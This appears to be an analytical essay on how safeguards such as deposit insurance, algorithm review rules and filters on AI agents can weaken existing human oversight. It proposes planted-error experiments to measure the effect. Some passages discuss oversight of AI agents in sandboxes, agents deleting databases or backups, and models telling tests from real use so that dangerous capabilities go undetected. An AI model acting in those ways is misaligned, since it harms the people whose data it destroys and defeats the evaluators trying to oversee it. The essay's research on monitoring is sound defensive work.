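Depositors in an uninsured bank have a reason to monitor it. If it makes risky loans, they can withdraw their money or demand a higher interest rate, a pressure economists call *market discipline*. Explicit deposit insurance removes much of their reason to monitor the bank by promising to repay them if it fails, usually up to a limit.

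Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga (1999), in *Market Discipline and Financial Safety Net Design*, measured the effect with data on about 2,500 banks from 1990 to 1997. They estimated the interest rate each bank paid by dividing its interest payments by its interest-bearing debt, then examined whether banks that looked riskier, with less capital, lower profits or fewer liquid assets, paid more. In many countries they did, even where the government insured deposits. But explicit insurance weakened depositors' oversight. Banks in countries that had it paid lower rates overall, and those rates depended less on the banks' risk, particularly on their liquidity.

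Comparisons between countries have weaknesses. Governments choose whether to introduce insurance, and those that do may differ in how well they supervise banks. The interest figures mix insured and uninsured debt. Countries without an explicit scheme often rescue depositors anyway, so the comparison group is partly insured, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. A bank's interest rate reflects how badly it wants money as well as how much its depositors trust it.

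In *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, Ioannidou and de Dreu address some of these problems by studying the introduction of deposit insurance in Bolivia alone, where they could separate depositors' behaviour from banks' demand for funds. Market discipline fell significantly once insurance covered more than 60% of a deposit, and disappeared when it covered the full amount.

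A simple calculation shows why the response might be abrupt. Suppose a depositor has $10,000 in a bank with a 2% chance of failing and losing it all, and finding a safe bank would take $90 worth of her time. Without insurance she expects to lose $200, so the search is worthwhile. At 50% coverage she expects to lose $100 and still searches, but at 60% she expects to lose $80 and doesn't. Depositors differ in their savings and patience, so total searching would fall more gradually, but it could still fall much faster than their share of the risk.

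Monitoring can also come back. Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga cite a study by Flannery and Sorescu of American banks' uninsured bonds between 1983 and 1991. Investors demanded noticeably more interest from riskier banks in 1989–91, when they had begun to doubt that regulators would rescue everyone. Differences between national banking systems can't explain this result, because the study compares banks within one country. But the banks' troubles in those years would have given investors other reasons to pay attention.

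Weaker monitoring also has a benefit, because depositors who monitor a bank can make it fail. In the standard model, by Diamond and Dybvig, a sound bank has lent its money for the long term and can't repay everyone at once. If depositors expect others to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, and this alone makes the bank fail. Insurance removes the reason to rush. Countries that had explicit insurance before the 2007–08 financial crisis saw very few runs by depositors, according to research cited in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Depositor Behavior in a Banking Crisis?*, while runs on uninsured wholesale funding were widespread.

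The original model assumes that banks hold only riskless assets, so it leaves out the main objection to deposit insurance. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024) explain in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* that once banks can choose their risks, insurance encourages them to gamble, since they keep the winnings and the insurance fund absorbs the losses. This is moral hazard in the strict sense. Kane has blamed the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s on fixed-price insurance and the late closure of failing banks. Other research has linked explicit deposit insurance to fragile banking systems across countries.

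Removing protection does not guarantee careful monitoring either. Silicon Valley Bank failed within two days in March 2023. Most of its customers were companies with more than the $250,000 that American insurance covers, so they had a strong reason to watch the bank. Yet it had been losing money on its bonds as interest rates rose, and they withdrew their deposits only at the end. Some may have expected a rescue, which they got when the authorities guaranteed all deposits. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt think this decision will make depositors even less watchful.

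Governments have generally known about this trade-off and designed deposit insurance with it in mind. Most schemes in the 1999 study capped the insured amount, and a few made depositors share any loss. International banking rules also require banks to disclose information so that investors can monitor them. When lawmakers insure small savers and give the monitoring to professional supervisors, they are deliberately replacing monitoring by depositors, and they expect depositors to stop reading their banks' accounts.

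### Human oversight as a reason to adopt an algorithm

In most of these cases, a technical or financial safeguard weakens oversight by people. Ben Green makes the reverse argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for example by letting an official override a score. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. In this case, human review is the safeguard, and it weakens the agency's scrutiny of an algorithm before buying it.

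Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 10% of applicants, and an agency adopts it only because officials will review each refusal. The agency expects the officials to catch 80% of the errors, which would leave 2% of applicants wrongly refused. If they catch only 30%, 7% are wrongly refused by a system that the agency would have rejected without the review requirement. The agency and the vendor can also blame the officials for any wrongful refusals they approved.

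Wisconsin's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, even though the program's workings were a trade secret. The court required that the score not determine the sentence and that reports containing the score carry written warnings. It accepted the program partly because judges kept their discretion.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee algorithms quite well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, presumably because they had other information about the family. Green's pessimism may therefore apply less to agencies whose reviewers have independent information than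 to those whose reviewers see only the algorithm's output.

People also want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to appeal to. And officials without an algorithm make mistakes too, so a rule that delays flawed algorithms could keep a worse way of making decisions in place. Green's proposal partly addresses this risk by requiring an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. An algorithm that clearly outperformed the existing officials should be able to meet these requirements.

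His claim about adoption is harder to test than his claim about what reviewers can do. It implies that agencies adopt worse algorithms when they have to provide oversight, so testing it would mean comparing them with similar agencies that have no such requirement. The court case shows that human discretion can serve as a justification, but not that the court would have banned the program without it.

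### Relying on a certificate or a good record

An organisation may also stop checking because a document records that somebody already has. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes organisations that carry out risk-management activities as an end in themselves, whether or not they reduce any risk. One of its examples is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways. Boeing did not tell pilots about these differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

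NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004 because its designers had specified the wrong orientation for small switches, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, a researcher on design and human error, guessed that the number of reviewers contributed, because each could leave the work to the others. The official investigation later listed unfounded confidence in designs inherited from earlier spacecraft among the causes, which is closer to Boeing's mistake than to social loafing. Both explanations could be true, but having fewer reviewers would not have helped if all of them believed that an earlier mission had already proved the design.

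The Fort Hood inquiry relied on a record in the same way. According to the political scientist Amy Zegart, who spoke on the same panel as Sagan, the official who looked into Hasan's emails spent four hours on the case, searched databases and interviewed nobody. He found only positive performance reviews. The army used those forms to decide promotions, and they had hardly any room for warning signs unless the reviewer wanted to block a promotion. The official was therefore judging whether Hasan was dangerous from reviews meant to judge whether he should be promoted.

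Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document that sets out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that emerging practices in the field may undermine established risk management. It also notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though there are documents for recording a model's intended uses and limitations.

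That omission probably reflects oversight that never existed. Blaming the frameworks would require evidence that companies used to list possible misuses and stopped once they had a framework to point to, or that companies without a framework list them more often. The growth of frameworks could equally mean that oversight is increasing. Most of these commitments are still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law. Companies were also building more capable models in the same period, which may have led to both the new safeguards and the new paperwork.

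### Safeguards as the reason for releasing a model

A company can defend releasing a new model by showing either that the model isn't capable of serious harm or that safeguards will prevent the harm it could do. In 2025 several companies moved towards the second defence. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

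When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold at which its policy required stronger protection, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore tightened security and added filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent that July. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable in that area as a precaution and activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy such a model once safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

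Whether this is risk compensation depends on what the company would have done without the safeguards. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm, and the safeguards prevent 90% of it. If the company would have released the model anyway, the safeguards reduce expected harm from 100 to 10. If it would have withheld the model, they increase expected harm from 0 to 10 by leading to its release. In that second case the company is compensating, like the lab in Trammell's model of capability choice.

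The company is also using the safeguards for their stated purpose. A framework that prohibits release without protection implies that adequate protection permits release, so the additional exposure is planned. The offset share can't measure the result, because a withheld model causes no harm for the safeguards to reduce, and so there was no expected gain to lose. The decision should depend on whether the model's benefits justify the 10 units of harm, which the company can debate openly beforehand.

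The company underestimates the risk of a release if the safeguards work less well than it assumed when it approved it. If they prevent 60% of the harm instead of 90%, the public bears 40 units of harm instead of the 10 the company accepted. The company also underestimates the risk if it lets the safeguards reassure it about dangers they don't address. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a coding agent from deleting a database. A company that tested its agents less thoroughly because the new model had "stronger protections" would be making the mistake that Viscusi attributed to parents who became less careful with every bottle in the cabinet. The published decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent don't show this happening.

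Safeguards could also reduce the effort that companies put into finding out what their models can do. Once Anthropic had applied the stronger protections, it could release Claude Opus 4 without establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that a firm answer needed further study, but the answer had become less urgent. Testing is also getting harder because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If capability testing became less thorough, it would therefore be hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the safeguards.

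Suppose a company tests an AI agent in a sandbox and nobody reads the agent's logs until the test is over. If staff used to read them during tests and stopped after the company improved the isolation, that is behavioural substitution. If the company weighed the risk and assigned the staff elsewhere, it is a planned replacement, and whether it was a good one depends on how reliable the isolation is. If nobody ever monitored such tests, the company may still have trusted the isolation too much, but it hasn't lost any oversight.

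After an accident, investigators would find unread logs in all three situations. To tell these apart, they would need to know who was monitoring earlier tests and what the company decided when it improved the isolation. Staff might say they had trusted the sandbox, and they might be right, but people who overlooked something have a reason to prefer that explanation. Similar tests that the company ran at the same time with weaker isolation would be better evidence. If staff monitored those closely but not the better-isolated ones, trust in the isolation is a likely reason for the unread logs. If they monitored neither, a shortage of staff or time is at least as likely.

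## When substitution is likely, and how to test for it

Before an accident happens, a company can find out whether a safeguard has displaced a check. It can judge in advance how likely this is, then plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Road safety research offers a starting point for judging the likelihood. In 2000 Hedlund proposed that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, presents these conditions alongside similar lists by other researchers.

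### Hedlund's conditions applied to a filter

An engineer will notice a filter that answers permission requests for her, because the prompts stop, but she may not notice one that occasionally blocks a command in the background while she approves the rest. Vrolix reports several studies in which drivers compensated more for measures that prevent crashes, such as anti-lock brakes, than for measures that only reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers get no feedback from an airbag until they crash. By analogy, engineers may react more to a filter that changes their queue of permission requests than to a sandbox that only limits damage.

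People may compensate for a safeguard without noticing it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants only about the eye tracker. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks that a helmet couldn't make safer. Gamble and Walker think the helmet brought safety to mind unconsciously. Many findings of this type, known as social priming, have failed to replicate, so this one is a weak reason to drop Hedlund's condition.

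A filter affects the engineer if it changes her work or her sense of danger. A changed sense of danger may not be enough to change her behaviour, since vaccinated Britons felt much better protected than unvaccinated ones but did not behave very differently. A filter that removes most of her prompts also changes her work.

An engineer usually has a good reason to read less. She saves many hours if she stops reading 10,000 commands a month, far more than the few minutes a driver saves by speeding up.

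Whether the engineer is free to read less depends on what her employer can enforce. According to Vrolix, drivers have a lot of freedom because police don't enforce most traffic laws strictly. A company can require a click on every command, but it can't easily make the engineer read the command before she clicks. The company has much more control over exposure, because it can limit how many actions the agent runs and which databases the agent can reach. Strict rules should therefore be better at preventing risk compensation than at preventing behavioural substitution.

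### Conditions that matter for oversight

Hedlund had in mind road users, whose own safety is at stake. Supervising an agent differs in ways that make substitution more likely. Most of the commands an engineer reads are harmless, so the work is tedious and rarely rewarding. She also shares responsibility with the filter and perhaps with colleagues, whereas a driver can't leave the steering to someone else.

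Errors may be rare or stay hidden. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a study of airport security by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, cites research showing that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. If a leaked password causes no trouble for months, an engineer who has stopped reading gets the same feedback during that time as one who reads everything.

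A filter may also seem to cover more than it does. A filter that recognises destructive commands doesn't check whether the agent has understood the task, but an engineer may become less careful about both. Similarly, some parents may have become less careful with every bottle in the medicine cabinet once aspirin came with a safety cap.

Finally, managers may use the time saved to increase output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene as one of the ways systems of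 interacting agents fail.

The table gives the evidence that each condition leads people to check less or take more risk.

| Condition | Status | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the safeguard | Inferred from other fields | Drivers compensated more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags, as Vrolix reports |
| It affects them | Inferred from other fields | Cyclists who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while a helmet made no difference to others |
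| They have a reason to change | Measured in AI systems, by self-report | AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were rushed or little was at stake |
| They are free to change | Only argued | Hedlund reasoned that people under tight control can't compensate |
| Checking is tedious | Measured in AI systems | People engaged more with AI output when verifying it took less effort |
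| Others share responsibility | Inferred from other fields | People who shared the monitoring of a machine, without individual feedback, found 25% fewer of its failures |
| Errors are rare or invisible | Inferred from other fields | People miss more targets when targets are rare, according to research that Buser and colleagues cite |
| The safeguard looks broader than it is | Inferred from other fields | Warnings on some false headlines made people readier to share unmarked false ones, though a similar experiment found no effect on belief |
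| Time saved goes to more output | Measured in AI systems, as a correlation | Review comments per line fell as the output of code grew, as Bodkin and colleagues found |

None of these results comes from an experiment that added a filter to an AI agent and counted what its supervisors then missed.

Substitution can be likely and still do little harm. Elvik, whose list Vrolix also sets out, expects people to adapt more when a measure has a larger effect. In the earlier model of the engineer who weighs effort against losses, she stopped doing most of her reading when the filter was strong, but the filter kept most of its benefit. With a weaker filter she cut her reading by less, yet the filter's whole benefit was lost. A company therefore needs to measure both the new safeguard and the existing check.

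### A test with planted errors

A company with 20 teams could turn the filter on for ten of them, chosen at random, and for the other ten three months later. Before and after the first ten teams get the filter, it would plant dangerous-looking commands among the prompts of all 20 teams. As in Anthropic's study of paid testers, only the displayed text would be false. The company would record the share of planted commands that people refuse, the time they spend on each prompt, how many actions the agents run and what the agents can access.

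The company should insert the planted commands after the filter's decision, because any that the filter blocked would never reach the engineers. The commands should be displayed like any others that the filter has passed, and should favour the kinds that it tends to miss, because human review can still add protection there. To measure the filter's own catch rate, the company can run a separate, representative set of commands through it. If the filter removes the prompts altogether, the company can plant errors in whatever people still check, such as the agent's plans or the finished code.

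The teams that get the filter later show what would have happened without it. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 45% on the early teams but only to 55% on the late ones, the filter probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. This estimate would be too low if engineers on the late teams had heard about the filter and relaxed too.

The other records help to explain a fall in the catch rate. Less time per prompt suggests that people are reading less. If the time hasn't changed, they may be looking without taking things in, like the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot. If the catch rate holds steady but the agents run twice as many actions, the heavier use could be due to risk compensation or something else. Before the test begins, the company should also write down any decision to reduce review, so that nobody later mistakes a planned replacement for a lapse.

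### How many errors to plant

Let p₁ be the catch rate without the filter and p₂ the catch rate with it. The usual approximation for the number of planted errors in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the filter made no difference, the test would give a false positive about once in 20 tries. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. For a fall from 60% to 45%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875 and the squared difference is 0.0225. The required sample is therefore 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 planted errors per group.

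| Catch rate without the filter | Catch rate with the filter | Planted errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 170 |
| 60% | 50% | 380 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
| 13.6% | 10% | 1,260 |

The last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers as its baseline. When people catch little to begin with, a company needs a very large test to detect a further drop.

These numbers assume that each planted error is an independent observation, but one engineer's results tend to resemble each other. If each engineer sees ten planted errors and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many planted errors, or about 320 per group. Engineers on the same team also influence one another, so a test with only two teams in each group would be weak however many errors it included. Subtracting each group's earlier catch rate, as in the example with the early and late teams,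 adds uncertainty and raises the requirement, before adjusting for correlation, from 170 to about 340 per group in each period.

Planting more errors finishes the test sooner but makes them more common than in ordinary work. In the running example, 1 command in 100 is harmful. If another 2 in 100 are planted fakes, engineers see three times as many dangerous commands as usual and will probably catch a larger share of them. The comparison between groups could still be fair, but both catch rates would be higher than in ordinary work.

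The company then has to convert the fall in the engineers' catch rate into an offset share. If that rate falls from 60% to 45% and the filter catches 80% of harmful commands independently of the engineers, the proportion missed by both rises from 8% to 11%, and the offset share is about 9%. If the filter catches only 30%, the same fall raises the proportion missed by both from 28% to 38.5%, and the offset share is about 88%.

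### The precedent in airport screening

Airports have long planted errors as part of ordinary work. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a security officer presses the alarm button, the machine shows her at once whether the threat was a projected one. If she misses a projected threat, a message tells her so (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The system measures officers' performance, gives them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and lets them see threats more often.

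Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. The machines projected a threat onto 2.9% of images. Small samples were unreliable because they randomly mixed easy and hard threats, but about 100 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7. This means that about 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. The result held only when the threats were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them.

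The scores also predicted how officers did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people catch real ones. However, an earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

The airport figures also suggest that a company could detect a decline across its teams well before it could fairly rank individual engineers. Comparing two groups might take 170 planted errors in each, spread over many people. The airport needed about 100 for each officer it judged. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person, which would take about 170 per officer by the formula they use. The number for engineers could differ because it depends on how much their skill varies.

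Planted errors can look artificial, which can make them easier to catch and lead a test to understate the miss rate. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers on 600 X-ray images with planted threats. Other officers had thought about one in six of these images looked artificial. The clue that mattered was a threat lying at an odd angle to the bag's other contents. They estimate that without such clues, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The problem was less common in fairly cluttered bags. Similarly, a planted command to delete a database would stand out less while an AI agent was migrating a database than while it was fixing a spelling mistake.

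The airport study supports using planted errors to measure substitution. It doesn't show whether substitution happens, because these scanners had no automatic explosive detection that could have led officers to relax. It also can't show how much projection improves detection, because all the officers worked with it.

### How good the remedies are

Planting errors and telling people which ones they missed has the best support. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more hidden defects after feedback, though practice may also have helped. In another experiment, expecting individual feedback largely prevented social loafing among people who shared the job of monitoring a machine. Both experiments were short, and people might lose interest in the feedback after several months.

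Asking for approval only at critical steps is promising, but the evidence is less direct. In Anthropic's study, testers who had already seen many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands than those early in a session, which suggests that people review prompts better when there are fewer of them. Only about 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible in Anthropic's data, so prompts for those alone would be rare. But software has to pick out the critical steps, and if it misclassifies a dangerous command, nobody will be asked to approve it.

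Most of the filter's known misses came from misjudging consent rather than danger, so one option is to ask the user to confirm whenever the filter detects serious danger, even if she seems to have consented. She would then also have to confirm some dangerous actions that she had requested.

Telling people what a safeguard doesn't cover takes almost no effort, but a general warning may have little effect. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues received such a warning and still missed most of the hidden defects, though they might have missed even more without it. A notice on each item, like the stamps on true headlines, may work better.

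Comprehension audits are only a proposal so far. Bodkin and colleagues want an independent auditor to select a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. As in a thesis defence, they would have to understand the design and how the code behaves, but they wouldn't have to explain aspects of a model that nobody in the industry understands. If they failed, they would have to stop work on that piece, and on any release that depended on it, until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

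The case for these audits rests partly on a 1996 experiment by Mosier and co-authors, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. An audit could reveal that loss of understanding. It would be less useful against a single dangerous command, because an engineer may explain the finished code well without knowing that the agent deleted a backup along the way. Staff might also pass the audit by studying an AI-written summary just beforehand.

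Minimum review levels, such as a rule that someone must read a fifth of all commands, have the weakest support. Engineers have less incentive to read commands as the filter improves, and a company can more easily verify that they signed off than that they read anything. Hospitals have the same problem with double-checking medicines. A minimum would be more credible if the company also planted errors in the commands that people had to read, since reviewers who approved commands without reading them would catch few of the errors.

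### Safeguards that look weaker than they are

Since people compensate for the protection they think they have, a safeguard should lose less of its benefit if they underestimate it. The earlier model, in which a lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, supports favouring such safeguards, other things being equal. Vrolix describes a similar idea from Klebelsberg about roads, that safety improves when a road becomes safer without seeming as much safer, and worsens when the feeling of safety grows faster than actual safety.

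In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) argue that a regulator should sometimes make an environment seem less safe. In their model, people misjudge risk and take more of it than they intended, so making the environment seem less safe can correct an error that is harming them.

The argument is weaker when people judge the risk correctly. In the reviewer model, the filter catches 80% of harmful commands. If the engineer knows this, she catches 12% of those it misses, and 17.6% of all harmful commands get past both checks. If her employer tells her that the filter catches only 30%, she catches 42% of those it misses, and 11.6% get through. Fewer commands do damage, but she works much harder, and the total of her effort and the expected losses rises by 40%. The deception is worthwhile only if the losses she ignores, which fall on other people, are more than 1.25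 times those she takes into account.

Deception has other drawbacks that the model leaves out. A manager who believes the false figure can't make a sound decision about planned replacement, and might reject a filter that would have prevented a lot of harm. Staff who discover the deception will have reason to doubt the next safety figure, even if it shows a real weakness. The deception would also be hard to keep up if outsiders could check published test results.

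A company can get some of the benefit honestly. It can correct people who overestimate a safeguard and publish the miss rate as prominently as the catch rate. It can also choose less noticeable protections, such as access limits that it documents openly but doesn't display beside every command. These protections would reduce compensation if Hedlund is right that people have to notice a safeguard before they respond to it.

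### When a check isn't worth keeping

These remedies make sense only if the existing check is worth preserving. Elvik expects people to relax in response to a safety measure mainly where they were already taking care. On this view, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when it is widened, but drivers who never slowed down have no caution to give up. Likewise, an engineer who already approves everything by reflex has no care to relax when a safeguard is added.

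If reviewers read commands as Anthropic's testers did, dropping review would raise the share of dangerous commands that get through from 10.4% to 11.0%. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 commands a month, 100 of them dangerous, and spends five seconds on each. Review then takes about 14 hours a month and stops roughly 0.6 dangerous commands that the filter would have missed, or one for about every 24 hours of reading. If about 80 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, the team could spend the same 14 hours on those alone, with more than ten minutes for each. Dissanayake and colleagues also accept that checking every action becomes unnecessary and costly as agents improve.

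Twenty-four hours may still be worth spending if the command would have destroyed a customer's records. A low catch rate can also come from a poor prompt, which the company could improve, for example by listing the files that a script would delete. And reviewers who rarely stop a destructive command may be better at noticing that the agent has misunderstood the task, which a test that uses only destructive commands wouldn't reveal. Before dropping the check, a company should therefore plant both destructive commands and misunderstandings that the filter is known to miss.
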